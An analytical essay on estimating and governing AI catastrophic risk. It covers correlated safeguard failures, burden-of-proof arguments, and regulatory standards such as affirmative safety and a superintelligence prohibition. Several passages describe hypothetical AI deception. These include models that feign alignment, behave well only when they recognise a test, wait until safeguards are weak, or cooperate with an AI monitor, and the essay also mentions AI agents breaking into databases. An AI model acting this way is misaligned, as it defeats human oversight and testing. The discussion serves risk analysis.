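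A developer might make such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that safety cases have become prominent in leading AI companies' policies, and tries to improve such cases using lessons from other safety-critical industries. Its worked example covers an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' goals and could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A later section discusses whether developers should have to provide such evidence.

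Fault trees and event trees belong to a wider method called probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version in which assessors search systematically for hazards, trace chains of causes forwards and backwards, and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. The workbook addresses one of the main complaints about WASH-1400, that outsiders could hardly follow its calculations, but it can't supply missing failure rates.

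In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to determine how confident to be in the conclusion, but the attempt can improve the safety case. The NRC reached a similar view of reactor calculations in 1979.

### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Many AI researchers hope to combine several imperfect safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail together once in 10 billion times if they were independent. If they always failed at the same time, the chance would still be 10%. Even if only a tenth of each safeguard's failures came from a cause that defeats all ten, they would fail together about 1% of the time, 100 million times as often as if they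 were independent.

Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning AI with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three methods fit easily into the way companies already train models: learning from human feedback, learning from another AI's feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. All three could fail in five of the same conditions:

- AI abilities increase very suddenly or to an extreme level.
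- A model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model draws the wrong general lesson from its alignment training.

A developer who used all three would have less protection than one might expect from three methods. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two methods with different weaknesses. In one, AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. In the other, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, which doesn't require a human to judge work beyond human ability. But both could fail if the model learns the wrong general lesson from its training, a weakness shared by six of the seven methods.

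Dung and Mai based these judgements on reading and reasoning, and they call them exploratory. Their table contradicts their text on whether one method is vulnerable to deception. They don't estimate how often any of the conditions will occur, so nobody can use their results to calculate what share of failures the methods have in common.

Shared causes matter less when the safeguards are unreliable. Two safeguards that each fail 30% of the time will both fail 9% of the time if they are independent, and about 10% of the time if a tenth of their failures are shared. They can't both fail more than 30% of the time, so assuming independence understates that rate by at most a factor of about three. For the two reactor pumps, the same mistake could understate it by a factor of 1,000. An estimate of AI risk near 5% can still be badly wrong, but ignoring shared causes can throw off an estimate of one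 in a million by much more.

### Missing data and uncooperative systems

Rasmussen's team had records of how often many components failed. Where they had none, they asked experienced engineers for estimates. The reviewers accepted this, noting that betting odds on horse races are also opinions but are remarkably accurate. They were much more worried about events that nobody had experienced, such as a large reactor vessel bursting. Nobody has experienced most of the later steps in a story about AI takeover either.

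*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is a difference of degree. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, its engineers also lacked large statistical trials. Decision-makers often have to use rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to act on the resulting probabilities, even though they remain imprecise.

AI systems also change quickly. The reviewers objected when Rasmussen's team applied results from two reactors to 98 others, and a new AI model may differ from its predecessor far more than one water-cooled reactor differs from another. Failure rates measured on one model may therefore be of little use for estimating those of a model released a year later.

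Testing the new model directly has a further problem. If a pump works 3,000 times in a row under realistic conditions, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. That inference assumes that the pump works the same way whether or not it is being tested. An AI system that could recognise a test might behave well in all 3,000 trials and differently afterwards, in which case the trials would show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

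A system that worked against its safeguards would also undermine the usual reason for having several. A backup pump protects a reactor because both pumps are unlikely to be broken by chance on the same day. A capable AI system could wait for a day when several safeguards were weak, or look for one method that defeats them all. If one of the safeguards is another AI system, the two might cooperate. Failure rates measured separately can't be multiplied then, because the system's choices would link the failures.

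### Finding the weak points

Defenders of these calculations say their main value is showing engineers what to fix. WASH-1400 found that the largest contributor to the risk of a meltdown in one common type of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which is meant to let water flow in only one direction. By the 1978 review, the industry had dealt with the problem in the reactors concerned. Engineers could see that this was worth doing without knowing whether the total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

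Even a ranking can be wrong if the calculation is much less accurate for one danger than for the others. Anyone who believed the one-in-a-billion figure for control rod failure would have ranked it near the bottom, though a different average made it 500 times more likely. A list also leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of, and the experiments with fault diagrams described earlier suggest that readers won't notice the gaps. Somebody also has to act on the findings, and before Three Mile Island the NRC had been slow to act on those about small leaks and human error.

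An AI developer could still use a fault tree in this way. If the tree showed that three safeguards all depended on the same test for deception, the developer would know that improving the test, or adding a safeguard that didn't need it, would help more than adding a fourth safeguard that relied on it. That would be true even if nobody knew whether the chance of all three failing was 1% or 10%.

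## Who has to make the case, those who expect disaster or those who expect safety?

When nobody can measure a risk well, people argue about which answer should stand until someone disproves it. Some assume that AI will be manageable, like earlier technologies, while others assume that building something more capable than people is dangerous. Each side puts the argumentative burden of proof on the other. The next section covers the practical question of whether developers should have to prove anything before they build.

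### The case for asking those who warn

According to a well-known slogan, extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the end of humanity would be about as extraordinary as an event can be. People have often predicted it and have always been wrong, and they have learned to live with every major technology so far. The burden of proof therefore seems to fall on those who think AI will break this pattern.

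Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They say they want to engage with these critics but can find no standard argument or single text to answer. One reader objected that Barnett and his colleagues would accept only empirical evidence, which rules out other kinds of argument in advance. Both complaints are partly right. Nobody can rebut an argument that its supporters haven't set out, but theory can also be a good reason for alarm, as when an engineer calculates that a bridge will collapse under a train before any train has crossed it.

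The failed predictions of extinction are weak evidence that extinction is unlikely. If a smoke alarm goes off every day whether or not there is a fire, the people in the house should ignore it, but they shouldn't conclude that the house can't burn. Similarly, a long run of false prophecies is a reason to give little weight to the next one, but not a reason to think extinction less likely than if nobody had ever predicted it. Any record of these predictions would also contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

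The history of technology is better evidence, but it has limits too. Suppose there have been a hundred major inventions and none killed everyone. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, humanity would still have had a 37% chance of surviving them all. The count alone therefore can't justify an estimate far below 1% for the next invention. People are much more confident than that about ploughs because they know how a plough works and can see that it couldn't kill everyone. To be equally confident about superintelligence, they would need a similar understanding of what it could do.

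### Thorstad's objection to the 1% reply

The philosopher David Thorstad has made a more detailed case against those who warn of disaster. His main target is longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of today's highest priorities. He thinks the case for longtermism depends on several claims that are implausible to begin with and that nobody has supported well enough. One is that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can do something about.

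Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to a reply he often gets. People who give this reply offer little new evidence for the disputed claim, but say it deserves at least a small probability, such as 1%, and that so much is at stake that 1% is enough. Adelstein, for example, argues that if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, the expected number is still 10^48.

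Thorstad's first objection is that anyone can make the same kind of argument for a disaster they have invented. Pascal's Wager is the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything they give up by believing. Critics have long answered that there might instead be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad similarly imagines a future in which somebody ties everyone up and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever. That would be terrible, but this is no reason to give it a 1% probability. People still have to compare how plausible the different futures are.

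He also points out that very low probabilities are normal for detailed claims. When claims exclude one another, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so at most a hundred of them can have 1% each. Longtermists often rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, and Thorstad breaks a strong version of it into four parts:

- Existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
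- It will fall quickly within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more.
- It will then stay low for a million years or longer.

He doesn't think it obvious that all four together deserve a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000.

Finally, he says the reply reduces the expected benefit each time someone uses it. Giving a probability of 1% to a claim that an argument needs makes the expected benefit a hundred times smaller, and doing this eight times leaves a probability of one in 10^16. That is below 5 in 10^16, the level at which the philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore a possibility altogether.

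This last objection is itself a step-by-step estimate, so the usual checks apply. If the eight claims are linked, accepting the first should raise the probability of the others. The time of perils hypothesis also matters mainly for deciding how much good preventing a catastrophe would do. Someone could reject its last three parts and still think AI has a 10% chance of ending human control this century.

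The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises in the essay, replied in the comments that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extremely implausible, including what he takes to be Thorstad's view that people couldn't settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. Chappell thinks someone who treats their own starting point as correct until argued out of it is "just stacking the deck", and that anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer an argument.

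Chappell is right about the burden of proof, but we still need to compare possibilities even if we accept his answer. He had already granted that one extreme possibility could be cancelled by an equally extreme one on the other side. Thorstad is right that a detailed story about the future should start with a low probability, but this applies equally to a detailed story in which governments, companies and AI systems all behave well for thousands of years.

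### The case for asking those who expect safety

Humans have never lived alongside something better than they are at nearly everything. In the closest comparisons, people have wiped out many less capable species, and powerful societies have often conquered weaker ones. These comparisons are loose, since people design AI systems, but they lead some to think that a prediction of safety needs at least as much support as a prediction of disaster.

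Cappelen and colleagues say their list of survival stories puts the burden on sceptics "to explain how humanity will survive". They argue that when a discussion starts from stories of destruction, the natural response is to call those stories speculative, which sceptics can do without saying what they expect to happen instead. Once sceptics offer their own story, such as a lasting worldwide ban, it may look just as speculative.

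It is reasonable to ask sceptics what they are relying on, but a poor answer from them wouldn't make destruction likely. *Defending Alignment*, Svarc's commentary on a paper by Cappelen and his co-authors, objects that the paper seems to assume a "default path" to destruction which alignment methods have to block. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that AI systems will favour some people's welfare over others' and so come into conflict with humans. Svarc answers that countries do this too. Most people would want an account of how countries would destroy humanity before concluding that they will, perhaps one that covers nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them.

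Cappelen and his co-authors also argue that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Svarc replies that a father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. To get from seeking power to destroying humanity, the argument needs the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of goals, an AI system would do best by pursuing power even if that destroyed humanity. Svarc says the paper never defends this premise.

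In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries leave one another alone partly because each can hurt the others. People may have no such deterrent against AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. The philosophers add that they meant their challenges only to lower the probability that alignment will succeed, not to prove that it will fail.

That is a good answer to the comparison with countries. But if the challenges are only reasons to lower a probability, readers have to weigh them against reasons to raise it, and neither outcome can be assumed by default. Svarc also notes that people could negate each survival story to get a matching list of doom stories. Those who warn of disaster would then have to do the explaining, though nothing about AI would have changed.

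### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

Some people think the future of AI is too uncertain for anyone to make a good case either way. The economist Tyler Cowen took this view in an essay that drew a sharp reply from the blogger Scott Alexander.

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology. When printing began, nobody foresaw that it would help bring about the scientific revolution or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks people should still be glad of it. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks that people who dwell on the question talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a society would adapt. In an EconTalk interview,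 *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that those who worry about AI need to make a more convincing case.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replies to Cowen, whose blog is Marginal Revolution (MR). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would relax just because they didn't know what to expect.

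Alexander considers three ways to make sense of Cowen's argument. One is that Cowen means things very rarely kill all of humanity, so the risk is low until someone gives strong evidence that this case is different. Alexander answers that this depends on which past cases people count. None of a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But a more intelligent species has followed an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and he says it wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests about 100%. His second count is shaky, since some of those species may have disappeared by evolving into the next. Still, the comparison shows that people who start from a low estimate have to defend it as much as people who start from a high one.

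Perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of many possibilities. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, or convert us to their religion. Someone who thought of a hundred outcomes of the visit, only one of them deadly, couldn't conclude that the risk was 1%, because the outcomes needn't be equally likely.

Or perhaps Cowen means that people should put the chance of anything unproved at zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic. As he tells it, doctors found no studies showing that the virus spread between people and told everyone to relax, though they also had no evidence that it didn't.

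Alexander also says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50%. But under this rule, a person who knew nothing about AI could give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will rule over people" and "AI will leave people in charge". These probabilities add up to 150%, even though only one of the outcomes can happen. Complete ignorance therefore doesn't justify a high estimate any more than a low one. Alexander's own figure for extinction, 33%, doesn't come from this rule. He says he reached it by thinking about the question a lot.

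He is also a little unfair to Cowen, who expects great upheaval, supports research on alignment and has funded some of it. Cowen's main reason for going ahead is that the period of stability is ending anyway, and that a pause might leave China to build the most powerful systems. That is an argument about what to do, and it could be right even if the risk were 20%. Radical agnosticism doesn't work as an argument about how likely disaster is, because if nobody can predict the effects of AI, Cowen can't predict, as he does, that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad".

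### Does dismissing the risk require high confidence?

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to show how little someone has to believe to take the risk seriously. He argues that superintelligence is possible and that people will probably build it eventually. He says nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, so there is at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He also says nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. He concludes that AI risk urgently needs research and precautions.

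Chappell's argument is aimed at people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. Suppose superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance of building it this decade is 1%, the risk is 0.1%. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would have to put the chance of building it at one in 100,000. So people who dismiss the risk also hold a very confident view about the future, and Chappell can fairly ask them to defend it.

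Thorstad could answer that such confidence is often easy to justify, and a commenter called fergusq argued roughly this. Superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance that it arrives in a given decade starts far below 1%. Only strong evidence could raise that chance, and fergusq saw almost none, because today's language models can't work out which abilities they lack and learn them efficiently. Chappell replied that this decade isn't typical, because AI has recently made surprising progress and a fair number of experts think that more of the same could lead to superintelligence soon.

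In fergusq's view, early progress is a poor guide to how soon more will follow. Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea were writing about Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose computer in the 1840s, but nobody built an electronic one until 1945. Chappell said that they should still have given rapid progress some chance, even if they were 99% sure of soon hitting a hurdle. In reply, fergusq accepted this but insisted that superintelligence would be the most extreme progress imaginable, so the burden of proof lies with whoever says it might be near.

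Another participant, David Mathers, suggested a rough calculation. If human-level or superhuman AI has a 25% chance of arriving in the next hundred years, spread evenly, the chance is 2.5% per decade. If the next decade is five times less likely than average, its chance is still 0.5%. Mathers thought 25% might be much too high, so this is only an illustration. But anyone who puts the next decade's chance far below 0.5% has to be very doubtful that such AI will arrive in the next hundred years, or think that almost all of the chance falls late in that period.

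Chappell has the stronger argument about the starting figure. Treating this decade as one drawn at random from all possible decades ignores the money, people and recent results that set it apart. They still disagree about whether current methods could lead to superintelligence, and fergusq has a real argument for doubting it. Those doubts have become harder to maintain since January 2026, given the enormous improvement in AI agents that Robins describes.

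Yarrow Bouchard, another critic, objected that nobody can test a claim such as "there is a 2% chance of superintelligence within ten years". If the decade passes without it, the person who said 2% can still think they were right. That is true, but it also applies to someone who said 0.002%, so the objection gives no reason to prefer the lower number.

Chappell's argument therefore succeeds against people who dismiss the risk without giving reasons. It doesn't show that disaster is likely, and he doesn't say it does. It is also a weaker case for spending money on AI safety. According to fergusq, many people already work on the problem, and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet. Even if that is right, it is a reason to spend the money elsewhere, not to think the risk is small.

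### Neither side is the default

Dung thinks neither side may assume it is right until someone proves it wrong, and that both should be confident only once they have strong arguments. He credits *AI Survival Stories* with making this clear, although Cappelen and his co-authors claimed to have moved the burden of proof onto the sceptics. Dung's reading is more defensible, because the survival stories show that sceptics have something to explain but don't reduce what those who warn of disaster have to explain.

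*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) gives a more general reason to agree with him, arguing that one-sided burdens are the exception. They make sense in court and in formal debates, which need a winner even when the evidence is poor and don't aim purely at the truth. When people are trying to find out what is true, everyone has to give reasons for the claims they make.

Others think ideas from law are also useful in ordinary arguments. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends this view against Hahn and Oaksford, two psychologists who had criticised it. Keeping track of who owes a reason helps a conversation progress. If Anna says that AI will probably kill everyone and Ben asks why, Anna should answer. If she can't, Ben needn't accept what she said. But if Ben then says that people are safe, he has made a claim of his own and should give reasons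 for it.

Many arguments about AI skip this last step. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten called the phrase "not convinced" a game of "null hypothesis football". A person who uses it can assume that the risk is zero until someone proves otherwise, but the other side could just as easily assume danger until someone proves that AI is safe. Ben's doubts about Anna's argument might leave him at 1%, 10% or 40%, depending on what else he believes.

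Some philosophers would still place a heavier burden of proof on certain claims. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster quote Bill Lycan's view that anyone who calls a thing impossible, when it isn't obviously so, "owes us an argument". In the AI debate, this rule applies equally to someone who says a machine could never overpower humanity and to someone who says nobody could ever align a superintelligence.

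Placing the burden of proof on only one side can also distort a step-by-step estimate. If only those who expect disaster have to explain their reasoning, only they will list steps whose probabilities critics can multiply, even if the sceptics' expectation of safety depends on just as many conditions.

### Arguing about starting points instead

People who think in terms of probabilities can do without the burden of proof. They begin with a prior, which is their probability for a claim before they consider some piece of evidence, and update it with Bayes' rule:

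new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

The slogan about extraordinary claims follows from this rule. Someone who gives a claim starting odds of 1 to 1,000 needs evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, just to reach even odds. But the rule doesn't determine which claims should start that low.

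In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and concerned experts who agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was that AI would kill off a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while for the concerned group, it was that people would stay safe alongside something smarter than they are. The sceptics gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.12% chance and the concerned group gave it 20%, a difference of about 200 times in odds. If they had agreed on the strength of all the evidence, the whole difference would have to come from their priors. Assigning the burden of proof to either group wouldn't have shown where the difference came from.

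A thread under Harms's post about Adelstein shows why it helps to separate the prior from the evidence. Harms had called it "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it isn't conclusive. This baffled a reader, since a lack of evidence sounds like a problem with the idea. Harms asked the reader to imagine somebody defending a wild theory with a bad argument. If the theory seemed 1% likely before, it should still seem about 1% likely afterwards. The accurate reason for rejecting the theory is its low prior, which the bad argument did not raise.

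The reader answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had written an entire book, and that if leading experts collect their best arguments and none is convincing, that counts against their conclusion. Harms agreed, but only for cases where we would expect good evidence to be available if the conclusion were true. He added that the book was a short introduction for the general public, and that no single book on such a controversial subject should make anyone extremely confident.

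Both can be right, depending on what a reader expected to find. Suppose the reader starts at 10% and thinks a book like this would have a 60% chance of being convincing if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it weren't. Finding it unconvincing should lower the estimate to about 5%. But suppose the danger would be hard to demonstrate in advance, so that the book would have only a 25% chance of being convincing even if the danger were real. Then the estimate should fall only to 9.4%, and the lack of proof doesn't bring it near zero in either case.

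Choosing a prior still raises Alexander's problem of which past cases to count. People who share his doubts call this "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer the other's comparison with one of its own. But people can weight several comparisons instead of picking one. If someone thinks AI is 90% likely to resemble earlier inventions, with a 1% risk, and 10% likely to resemble a more intelligent rival species, with a 50% risk, their overall estimate is 5.9%. Cutting the risk if AI resembles earlier inventions to 0.01% lowers the estimate only to about 5%. Keeping that risk at 1% but doubling the chance that AI resembles a rival species to 20% raises the estimate to 10.8%.

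In an estimate like this, the long safe record of other technologies makes little difference. The answer depends mostly on how much AI resembles a rival, which people can investigate. The cases Robins describes, in which AI systems knowingly broke into other organisations' databases, are a reason to give the comparison more weight. But developers can test an AI system, retrain it or decide not to release it, a kind of control no earlier species had over its successor.

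## Should developers have to show safety before they build?

A rule about building AI systems needs a default, even if neither side of the argument is the default, because while people argue about whether a new system is dangerous, its developer either may build it or may not. Who should bear this practical burden of proof depends on the probability of harm, but also on how bad each kind of mistake would be, who has the relevant information, and whether people could undo a mistake.

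### When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose a company wants to build a system that might cause a disaster, with 1,000 units of harm. A year of safety work first would remove the danger, but the delay would lose 10 units of benefits. If the chance of disaster is p, the expected loss is 1,000 × p from building now and 10 from waiting. The two are equal when p is 1%. At 0.5%, the expected loss from building now is 5 units, so building now is the better choice. At 3% it is 30, so the company should wait, even though the system would probably be harmless.

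Safety work rarely removes a whole danger. If r is the share it removes, waiting is worthwhile when

p × r × cost of harm > cost of delay.

If the year's work removes only half the danger, waiting becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds 2%. If it removes none, waiting isn't worthwhile at any level of risk, though it might still be better not to build the system at all.

The burden of proof matters when estimates of p run from, say, 0.1% to 10% and nobody can show which is right. The company can then build if the rule requires evidence of danger, but must wait if the rule requires evidence of safety. If everyone agreed on p, they could compare the expected losses from building and from waiting, and would not need a burden of proof.

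A company usually knows more about its AI system than anyone else does. If it may build until somebody shows danger, it has a reason not to look for any. Requiring it to show safety first gives it a reason to investigate, but also a reason to present weak evidence as strong, so somebody else has to check the evidence.

When mistakes are reversible, people can often try something and see what happens. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but it can't recall a model that anyone could download, and nobody could reverse a successful AI takeover. A government can usually end a delay. However, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard warns that some rules may also be impossible to undo. He fears that laws requiring models themselves to be safe, rather than regulating how people use them, could concentrate power so severely that society collapses. Anyone who takes this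 possibility seriously should count it among the risks of delay.

### The comparison with medicines

In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) argued that AI developers should face the kind of rule that American drug companies face. A drug company has to run trials, report the risks and wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug before selling it, even if nobody has shown that the drug is harmful. At the time, some people said that an AI company should be free to release a model as long as ARC Evals, an outside testing group, found nothing wrong with it. Akash objected that outside testers have less money, expertise and access than developers, and that their tests might miss a model that hides what it can do.

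The FDA got this power because of disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar system for AI, describes how an American company in 1937 checked a new liquid medicine only for flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs were safe and effective. Lawmakers could learn from these disasters because nearly everyone survived them, but they could not write a rule after an existential catastrophe.

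AI regulators would also have much less data than the FDA, which has more than a century of experience with drugs. The American aviation regulator requires companies that launch rockets to show that the expected number of casualties from certain hazards is at most 0.0001. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AI, for the same reasons that the calculations used for reactors are hard to apply to it.

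*Certified Safe* still recommends requiring regulatory approval in stages. The regulator would first authorise a training run, then agree with the developer on requirements and experiments to test each one, and finally set conditions for release. Controls would have to begin before training because someone could steal a finished model, or the company could secretly use it in-house.

Readers of *Reframing the burden of proof* disagreed about whether the FDA was a good example. One thought it had often kept safe and effective medicines off the market, and preferred the example of aviation, which is better regarded. Another replied that aviation regulators have an easier choice, because being too cautious about an aircraft mostly costs money, while people die if regulators are too cautious about a vaccine. If AI turns out to be useful in medicine, its regulators will face the same hard choice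 as vaccine regulators.

### What would count as showing safety?

A more hostile reader told Akash that anyone who wanted to ban AI development should say so. The reader argued that requiring proof of safety makes sense when people know that some designs are safe, but nobody knows what such proof would look like for AI. The reader expected a strict rule to stop all development. Under a loose one, companies might submit a 6,000-page document that only large firms could afford to produce, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never uses a racial slur.

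Akash answered that he wanted evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, which might include evidence about how a developer had trained the model. Another commenter suggested calling it a "burden of evidence", and expected a company to report how hard it had tried to make its model misbehave and that it had found no problems. This is close to the standard Akash was attacking, except that the company itself looks for the problems.

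In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Akash Wasil, who wrote the post, and his colleagues described a stricter standard. Regulators would set a limit for each kind of risk, and developers would have to show that they stayed below it. As an illustration, they suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control. Developers could offer four kinds of evidence:

- **Behaviour.** A non-expert helps to train a model for some task. An expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or has only learned to give answers that the non-expert believes.
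- **Internal workings.** Developers receive perhaps 100 models that give identical answers in a test, and have to identify the deceptive ones from what happens inside them.
- **Development.** Developers prove mathematically that their way of building the system keeps it within certain limits.
- **Operations.** The company shows that it can protect its models from theft, respond to emergencies and take its employees' safety concerns seriously.

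Wasil and his colleagues conceded in 2024 that much of this evidence did not exist. Research on models' internal workings had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and researchers had few formal guarantees for leading models. They answered that not understanding a system is itself a source of risk. That is a good answer, but it largely concedes the hostile reader's point. If no developer can meet the standard, the rule bans the most capable systems until one can.

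A limit of 1 in 100,000 would be very hard to meet even with better tools. To be 95% confident that a system fails less often than that, a developer would need about 300,000 realistic trials without a failure. If there were even a 1% chance that the safety argument was badly wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be ten times the limit. *Certified Safe* mentions a more practical standard, under which developers reduce the risk as far as they reasonably can and regulators reject anything that is still clearly unacceptable.

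A reader of Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argued that evidence about advanced AI will be sparse and that companies will be able to hide whatever looks bad. It therefore matters whether people conclude that companies can't show safety or that nobody has shown a risk. The reply agreed that the burden should be on developers, but predicted that asking for safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. The post instead recommends reports on how large the risks are. A company could admit to a 3% risk in such a report, though somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. This is a clear advantage over safety cases, because a company that must argue for safety has a strong incentive to leave that number out.

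### A prohibition that scientists could end

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift it only once scientists broadly agreed that development would proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Stuart Russell, another signatory, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

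*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, describes an objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball. Ball would have stayed silent if the statement's signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about waiting until someone had proved it safe, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue in practice. He also thought that enforcing the prohibition would require a worldwide authority with dangerous powers.

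Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied, correctly, that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. The difference in enforceability matters more for the prohibition than for the statement. People can agree on a goal without a plan, as Scott Alexander argued in the same exchange, but they can't judge the prohibition's downsides until someone proposes a way to enforce it. Zvi signed the statement but doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and he wants people to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things.

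Requiring a consensus also gives a minority of scientists great influence. If 70% of experts put the risk at 0.1% and 30% put it at 10%, there is no consensus, and the prohibition stays. In the earlier example, that would be the right decision, because the average estimate is about 3% and waiting is worthwhile above 1%. But if waiting meant losing 50 units instead of 10, it would be worthwhile only above 5%, and the prohibition would do more harm than good.

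### Would caution have blocked earlier technologies?

One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Andreessen (2023), makes the same complaint about the precautionary principle, which he thinks "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". His main example is nuclear power. He also argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

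Precautionary principles all recommend acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two of the best known. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Andreessen's objection has some force against Wingspread but little against Rio, since blocking nearly all progress would not be cost-effective.

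His examples are also technologies that turned out well. The European Environment Agency has collected cases that turned out badly, including asbestos, benzene and leaded petrol, in which people usually acted late despite early warnings. That collection is one-sided too, because it covers substances now known to be hazardous. A fair test of caution would also count warnings that proved false.

Nuclear power is also a less clear example than Andreessen thinks. The economist Quiggin (2023) points out that the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar power a year, almost as much as the total capacity of its nuclear plants. Progress in energy continued through cheap solar power, though that can't undo the pollution from coal that people burned in the meantime.

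A simple calculation can test Andreessen's claim that waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would postpone this benefit by a year, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay would then save lives on average if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's original 5% estimate would favor the delay if it removed more than about a sixth of that risk. If the delay removed less, Andreessen would be right.

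Under maximin, a strict precautionary rule, people avoid such calculations and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use it only when four conditions hold: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the danger is realistic. Extinction is unacceptable, and many people distrust every published probability of it. But a patient whose disease AI might cure cares a lot about the gains, and sceptics deny that the danger is realistic. Maximin therefore won't persuade anyone who cares about the gains or doubts the danger.

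### The danger of many small steps

Vredenburgh raises a problem for people who do accept a precautionary principle. The principle applies only when a serious harm is likely enough, but the likelihood depends on how many choices they consider together. Suppose a government will step in when the risk of extinction exceeds 1%, and each new AI model adds a risk of 0.01%. No single model comes near the limit, so the government allows each one for its benefits. A thousand such models would together create a risk of about 9.5%.

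The principle doesn't specify whether to judge one model or the whole series. The 1 in 100,000 limit suggested in *Affirmative safety* has a similar gap, because a thousand models that each just met it would together carry a risk of about 1%.

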